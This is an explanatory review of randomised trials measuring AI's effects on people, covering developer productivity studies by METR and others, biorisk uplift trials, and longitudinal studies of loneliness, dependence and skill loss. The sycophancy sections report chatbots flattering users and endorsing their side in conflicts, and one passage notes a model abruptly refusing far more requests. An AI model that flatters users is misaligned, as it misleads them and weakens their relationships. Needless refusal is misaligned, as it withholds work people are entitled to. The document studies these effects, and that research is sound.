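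Some people may get better results with a model because they are better at judging what information it has and what they need to tell it. Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to rate participants' messages for signs of this skill. People with higher ratings did better when they used AI, but the ratings had no clear relationship with how well people did alone. The same person also got better replies on questions where their messages showed more of this skill than usual. The study didn't assign people to write such messages, so it can't show that teaching the skill would improve results.

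Riedl and Weidmann also argue that people and models achieved together what neither could have achieved alone. Their main evidence is that people improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. For comparison, they analysed Bansal's 2021 experiment, in which people saw fixed advice and could not ask the AI anything. There, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

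The argument depends on what it means to say that the model "could not solve" a question. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama alone 39%. These scores match ChatBench's averages over the 396 questions when the models had to answer with a single letter. When the models could answer in free text, they averaged about 87% and 64%. People using GPT-4o got about 78% right, so they beat its single-letter score but not its score when it could write out its reasoning, as it could in their conversations. GPT-4o may therefore have been able to solve some of the questions that seemed beyond it. People using Llama still scored 5 to 9 points above its free-text result, which is better evidence that they contributed something the model lacked. This problem does not affect the estimates of people's two skills, which do not use the models' solo scores.

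## Randomised trials of what AI access changes, 2023 to 2026

ChatBench compared how people answered exam questions with and without a chatbot. Employers want to know whether AI speeds up real work, and governments want to know whether it could help someone make a weapon. Researchers study these questions with uplift trials, in which they randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people without it.

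### What an uplift trial estimates

Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do. Each person has two possible outcomes, one with access and one without, and the trial estimates

uplift = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

Nobody can observe how the same person would do a task for the first time both with and without AI access. If access is assigned at random, the results of the group without it show roughly what the other group would have achieved without AI. If 60 of 100 people with access complete a task and 45 of 100 without access do, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29.

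The formula measures the effect of having access to AI, whether or not people use it. If AI adds 20 points for people who use it but only half of those with access do, the uplift is 10 points. A company deciding whether to buy licences for its staff needs the 10-point figure.

Uplift can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that organisations use the word in conflicting ways. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI might give to people planning harm, and OpenAI uses it for differences between versions of a model.

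Early trials with programmers found large gains. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues reported that programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, took 56% less time to write a very basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests. In 2024 Elise Paradis and colleagues found a 21% gain in a trial at a company. Other studies followed programmers in their ordinary jobs and found that output, such as lines of code, rose by 14% to 51%.

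In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) saw problems with measuring productivity by having programmers write a basic web server or by counting their output. Writing a basic web server is unlike most programming work, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Output can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing.

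### Experienced developers took 19% longer

Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the draw, AI could not change what counted as a task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded how long they spent. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

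The researchers expressed the effect as a percentage change in time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% means that tasks take half as long. METR's result was +19%, so a task of 100 minutes would take 119 when the developer could use AI. The 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%. (The simple averages differed by 34%, but chance had put slightly longer tasks in the AI group, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.)

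| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' mistake is surprising because the measured times came from their own records. They were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest (forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But a developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours doesn't learn how long it would have taken without AI. Some also reported that working with AI took less effort, which a person could easily mistake for speed.

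The trial gives stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's published interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which misses the stricter threshold. A 99.5% interval would run from roughly −5% to +48%, which includes zero but excludes the 20% saving that the developers believed they had made.

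In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, which may partly explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which fits the idea that experts gain less from a tool that lacks their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues caution that the result could be the opposite for small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI systems could speed up even these developers.

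### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they supplied more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) reported the results early the next year but warned that they were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

| | Estimated change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
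|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because random assignment would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

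Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This can make the estimated time saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. With AI, six still take two hours and four take 30 minutes. If the developer submits the six and only one of the four, the estimate leaves out three of the four tasks on which AI saves time.

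| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's work | 10 | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| Tasks submitted to the trial | 7 | 14 | 12.5 | −11% |

Assigning tasks by coin flip still gives the right answer for the seven submitted tasks, which is −11%. But AI reduces the time for this developer's whole workload by 30%, and the trial can't detect that even if it recruits more such developers. The second METR trial had more than three times as many tasks as the first, but it was a worse measure of what METR wanted to know.

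An outside analysis of METR's data supports this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If developers held back mostly tasks of that kind, including them would have raised the average saving.

Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they did submit when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks, only the shorter ones remain in the group without AI, and working without it looks faster than it is. Agents, AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for some time, also made hours hard to count. If an agent runs for three hours while its user spends 20 minutes giving instructions and the rest on something else, the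 user could record either three hours or 20 minutes.

METR thinks that these developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates understate the gain. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how large the increase was.

Other designs might help, but each has a drawback. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would stop participants from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent picking, but it would mean returning to artificial work like the web server task.

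### Staff records, a survey and a company audit

In December 2026, METR's website still featured the 2025 trial and listed no newer one. METR has instead published several studies that use cheaper methods.

In February 2026, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff member spent. The estimated time without AI was 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials may not capture this way of working well, because they assign tasks one by one.

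METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain. People use an agent where they expect it to help, so the records leave out the rest of their work. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half gets only 2.5 times as much done. People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member assessed eight pieces of code and judged that three or four would not have existed without AI.

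This last point affects any estimate of how much faster AI makes someone. In a note from May, METR (2026) gives an example in which a document takes one hour to write and a piece of code takes five. AI cuts the time for code to one hour but doesn't change the time for documents. An engineer who spends four hours a day on each goes from producing 4 documents and 0.8 pieces of code to producing 4 of each. METR defines the value of a day's work in this example as the square root of the product of the two quantities.

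| What is compared | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work | 8 hours without AI / 4.8 with it | 67% |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 124% |
| Time needed for the new day's work | 24 hours without AI / 8 with it | 200% |

The engineer can truthfully report that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI. But the day's work is only about 2.2 times as valuable as before, because without AI the engineer would have written less code.

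Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found the same pattern. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. METR doubts even the lower figures, since developers in its own trial had misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven workers said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

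METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

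The audit covers the pace of AI research, which is the outcome METR cares about most and which a trial of two-hour tasks can't measure. But the audit had no comparison group working without AI, so the 80% figure depends on how well METR could rule out other causes. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### More code, but few more releases

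The choice of outcome matters at least as much when researchers count what people produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated how much different kinds of output rose after developers adopted three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

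| Output | Level after adopting all three (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A headline could therefore cite the same study to claim that AI raised programmers' output by 30%, by 180% or more than seventeenfold. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but the total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace.

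Developers in this study were not randomly assigned a tool but chose when to adopt one, and they may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer from the same week one year earlier who had been about equally active over the preceding 12 weeks. They also found that adopting coding tools without AI did not produce the same jump. These checks make it less likely that busy periods explain the whole increase, but they can't rule it out as random assignment would.

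Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide when to release it. In July, METR (2026) asked a similar question about how much more a researcher's work is worth if they produce eight times as much code. The answer depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as ideas and experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution.

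Suppose that code has a weight of one third in the value of the work, and everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, a common assumption, eight times the code multiplies the value by

8^(1/3) = 2

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between code and the human effort that follows it. The standard formula then gives

[⅓ × 8^(−3) + ⅔]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.14

The value rises by 14%, and even an unlimited amount of code would hardly increase it further. (The weight of one third is invented.)

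Bottlenecks may not be the only reason for the gap. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study did not measure software quality directly, and it left out programs that companies write for their own use.

The results of METR's first trial and this study could both be correct for the tools of early 2025, because a developer can save more and longer sets of changes while taking more time to finish each piece of work to a demanding project's standards.

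### Changing models, contaminated controls and uneven skill

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Many of the difficulties the interviewees described are familiar from other trials, but some are worse with AI or rarely arise elsewhere.

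An AI company can change its model in the middle of a study without telling anyone. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and the researchers could no longer get the old version. If an update reaches everyone at once and at the same stage of their work, the comparison between the groups may still be fair, but the result covers more than one version of the model. If people take part at different times, some of them use a different version from the others. The interviewees wanted companies to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

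People in the control group may use AI in secret. Suppose that AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 40% to 60%. If 30% of the control group uses it anyway, the group's completion rate rises to 46%, and the estimated uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 14. In a study of dangerous uses, this error makes a model look safer than it is. Researchers can block websites or lend participants restricted laptops. They can also promise not to punish anyone who admits to cheating, and then check how much the results change when those people are excluded.

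Participants may also pass on what they learnt from AI to colleagues in the control group. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to consider this when choosing whom to randomise. If the members of a team share their work, a trial can assign whole teams to AI or no AI. This makes the results less precise, because ten teams of ten people provide less independent evidence than 100 people working separately.

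Even control participants who follow the rules may use AI. METR's first trial, for example, let developers in the condition without AI use search engines, some of which rely on AI. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state exactly which tools the control group had, since uplift over a library differs from uplift over a modern search engine.

Differences in skill also complicate these trials. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little because they don't know how to use the tool, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure participants' experience beforehand and balance it between the groups, or train everyone first. Neither method shows how much people will gain after years of practice, which governments often want to know when a company releases a model.

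Trials of biological risk face most of these difficulties. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. On written tasks about creating a biological threat, average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison was between about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

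Researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about, so students and scientists stand in for them. Researchers also have to limit the routes participants may take, because otherwise they couldn't score the results. One of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

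## Effects on users over weeks and months, 2024 to 2026

An uplift trial can often measure how well someone does a task within a few hours, but it may take weeks to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, more dependent on it, less skilled or surer of a mistaken belief. First impressions can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots designed to befriend people with chatbots designed to keep their distance. After one conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

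### Testing exchanges instead of single replies

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that harm can build up over many exchanges even if every reply looks acceptable. One slightly biased answer about a job applicant may change nothing, but a manager who gets such answers every week may start hiring differently. Sympathetic replies can lead to emotional dependence over months. Some behaviour, such as a model claiming human-like desires, may appear only after several turns, so a test of first replies would miss it.

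They make three criticisms of existing tests: most are static, most assume a single "universal" user, and most measure what a model can do instead of how it affects people. Assuming a universal user is a problem because models adjust their replies to the user. Researchers have found that some models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seems to be asking, and that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

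Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers first identify what the user wants and who might be harmed. A user may intend harm, suffer it, or cause it by accident. Researchers would then describe how they think the harm happens. For example, a model's warmth might lead someone to rely on it for emotional support and put off seeing a professional. A trial can test this by varying the warmth and measuring the delay.

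The evidence can come from records of real chats, controlled studies or simulated users. Chat records are realistic but rarely establish causes. Controlled studies can establish causes, but they are expensive and artificial. Using simulated users puts no one at risk, but they may not behave like real people.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use",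 meaning compulsive use that causes problems elsewhere in life.

Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly on average. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The differences between conditions were small. Among people with the same daily use, voice chatbot users scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own.

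Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. Fang and colleagues emphasised this result, but usage wasn't randomised, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so the heavier users chose to continue well past the required five. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more. The analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the study. A trial that assigned people to either five or thirty minutes a day would test the effect of heavy use.

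The comparison between voice and text has a related weakness, even though participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and voice users about 6, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. In effect, they compared text and voice users who spent the same amount of time, say five minutes a day. Because that is more than average for text and less than average for voice, the adjustment compares relatively keen text users with relatively reluctant voice users. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, the voice chatbots will look better than they are.

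### Flattering answers

Sycophantic answers can win users' approval, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how such answers affect people, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The table shows how much endorsement changed participants' responses on seven-point scales.

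| | First imagined-dilemma experiment | Second imagined-dilemma experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to return to the source of those replies. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted replies less when they were labelled as AI, but those replies influenced them just as much.

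Users may therefore prefer answers that are worse for them. The evidence for this is strongest in the imagined dilemmas, where outside judges had already decided that the person was at fault. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The experiments also lacked a neutral condition. The 1.04-point gap in the live chat is between endorsement and disapproval, so flattery may have raised people's certainty, criticism may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

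In a longer trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. To produce the neutral version, the researchers used a second call to the model to remove approving language from each reply.

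By the end of the study, people who used the flattering version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with others.

The evidence for lower satisfaction is weaker than the paper's title implies. Satisfaction was not one of the four primary outcomes the researchers named in advance. Three of those four, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person, showed no significant difference between the flattering and neutral versions. The reported difference in satisfaction is also between two chatbots, so it does not show that flattered users would have been happier with no chatbot.

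In a separate experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Skill after the AI is removed

A person can do well with a model's help and learn little. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

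The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Participants who were weak at fractions could pass this check only by copying answers from GPT-5, which the control group did not have. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions than the remaining AI group.

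Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. They then excluded similar shares of the two groups, 12% and 13%.

| Final three problems, without AI | First experiment, control | First experiment, AI earlier | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 74% | 57% | 77% | 71% |
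| Skipped | 11% | 20% | 7% | 10% |

The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (95% interval roughly 1 to 12). The difference in skipping, which the researchers used to measure persistence, was no longer statistically significant.

In the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

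The second experiment is good evidence that people who have just had AI help do slightly worse without it, but weaker evidence that they have lost skill. The control group had just practised on 11 problems and seen corrections of their mistakes, so the AI group may have missed some practice without forgetting anything. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again.

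*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments like this one do not establish lasting loss of skill. It also describes a high-school maths trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which unrestricted AI help improved students' performance during practice but lowered their scores later, when they worked without it. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. The effect on learning may therefore depend more on how the AI helps than on whether students have it.

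*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Here too, participants had chosen whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference.

### More attachment, but no better wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one of the largest of the longer trials. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set its friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. The five levels ranged from distant to friendly, with the model's normal behaviour in the middle. In their tests, asking for a different manner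 barely changed strongly steered versions, but it did change the unsteered model and models that relied on written instructions.

People who used the friendly versions reported more sadness at parting from the chatbot, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Both effects were largest for moderately friendly versions. Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm over four weeks.

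Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study whose participants had talked to the chatbot only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, participants said goodbye to friendly and distant versions about equally often, so this test only partly supports the questionnaire results.

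*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial by the same institute, with 2,302 participants in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Their long-term wellbeing was no better than that of participants who had only casual conversations.

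Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied personalisation in *Tailored to you* (2026). For five days, 992 people talked to a model about relationships. The model either remembered their earlier conversations, knew their answers to a survey, or had no personal information about them. The researchers attributed changes in how close people felt to the model, and how useful they found it, more to repeated use than to personalisation. But they randomised only the personalisation, and no group stopped after the first day, so the effect of repeated use is hard to separate from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

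Some studies found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each session with a companion chatbot than before it. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group. The researchers suggest this may be because the daily check-ins felt caring.

A control activity can also show whether a habit is specific to chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers had people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later.

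### Two weeks without AI

As more people use AI, it becomes harder to find participants who have never used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Dora Zhao, Grace Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied regular users who stopped. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 services in the participants' browsers. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

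Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants wrote that they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or time spent working.

The loneliness result had a p-value of 0.03, so it needs repeating. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it more.

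The MIT and OpenAI study linked heavy use to loneliness. If long daily use makes people lonely, heavy users should benefit most from stopping. The trial by Zhao and colleagues did not find that heavier daily users benefited more, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did.

### Self-reports, dropouts and changing models

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. But participants in Zhao's trial knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel better. People can also misreport their behaviour. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported much less AI use than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages or time spent.

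Dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In Zhao's trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group. Pay may explain this, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. Dropout could account for the whole 0.10 difference only if loneliness fell about 0.7 standard deviations more among the extra dropouts from the one-day group than among those who stayed. That is a large gap, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result.

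Dropout is a bigger problem in longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, but only 37.1% responded to a second survey about a year later. The study links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, but nobody was randomly assigned a companion, and people who left the service or were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

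A company is also more likely to change its model during a long trial. A trial using ChatGPT in late April 2025 could have included several days of the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed version of GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues by using a model whose weights anyone can download. But fixed models become outdated, and the GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, more than a year before the flattery trial began.

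### Consent and vulnerable users

The people a chatbot might harm most are also the hardest to study ethically. Someone who has become attached to a chatbot may find it difficult to leave a trial, and taking the chatbot away at the end could cause distress.

Researchers have used several safeguards for participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they asked about fairly minor conflicts to limit distress. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues let people have their data deleted after learning the study's purpose. They also changed their model's instructions before the main trial, because a pilot with 119 people showed that the model sometimes intensified the emotion in a conversation.

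These precautions make trials safer but less informative about severe harm. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no such case. If one case did occur, the researchers could not tell from it alone whether the chatbot was the cause. The average effect in a trial can therefore be near zero even when the chatbot seriously harms a few people.

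Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users to study children or people at risk of emotional attachment. Researchers could use these simulations to check how a model replies to someone in distress, but they would still need evidence from real people to learn how those replies affect a person a month later.
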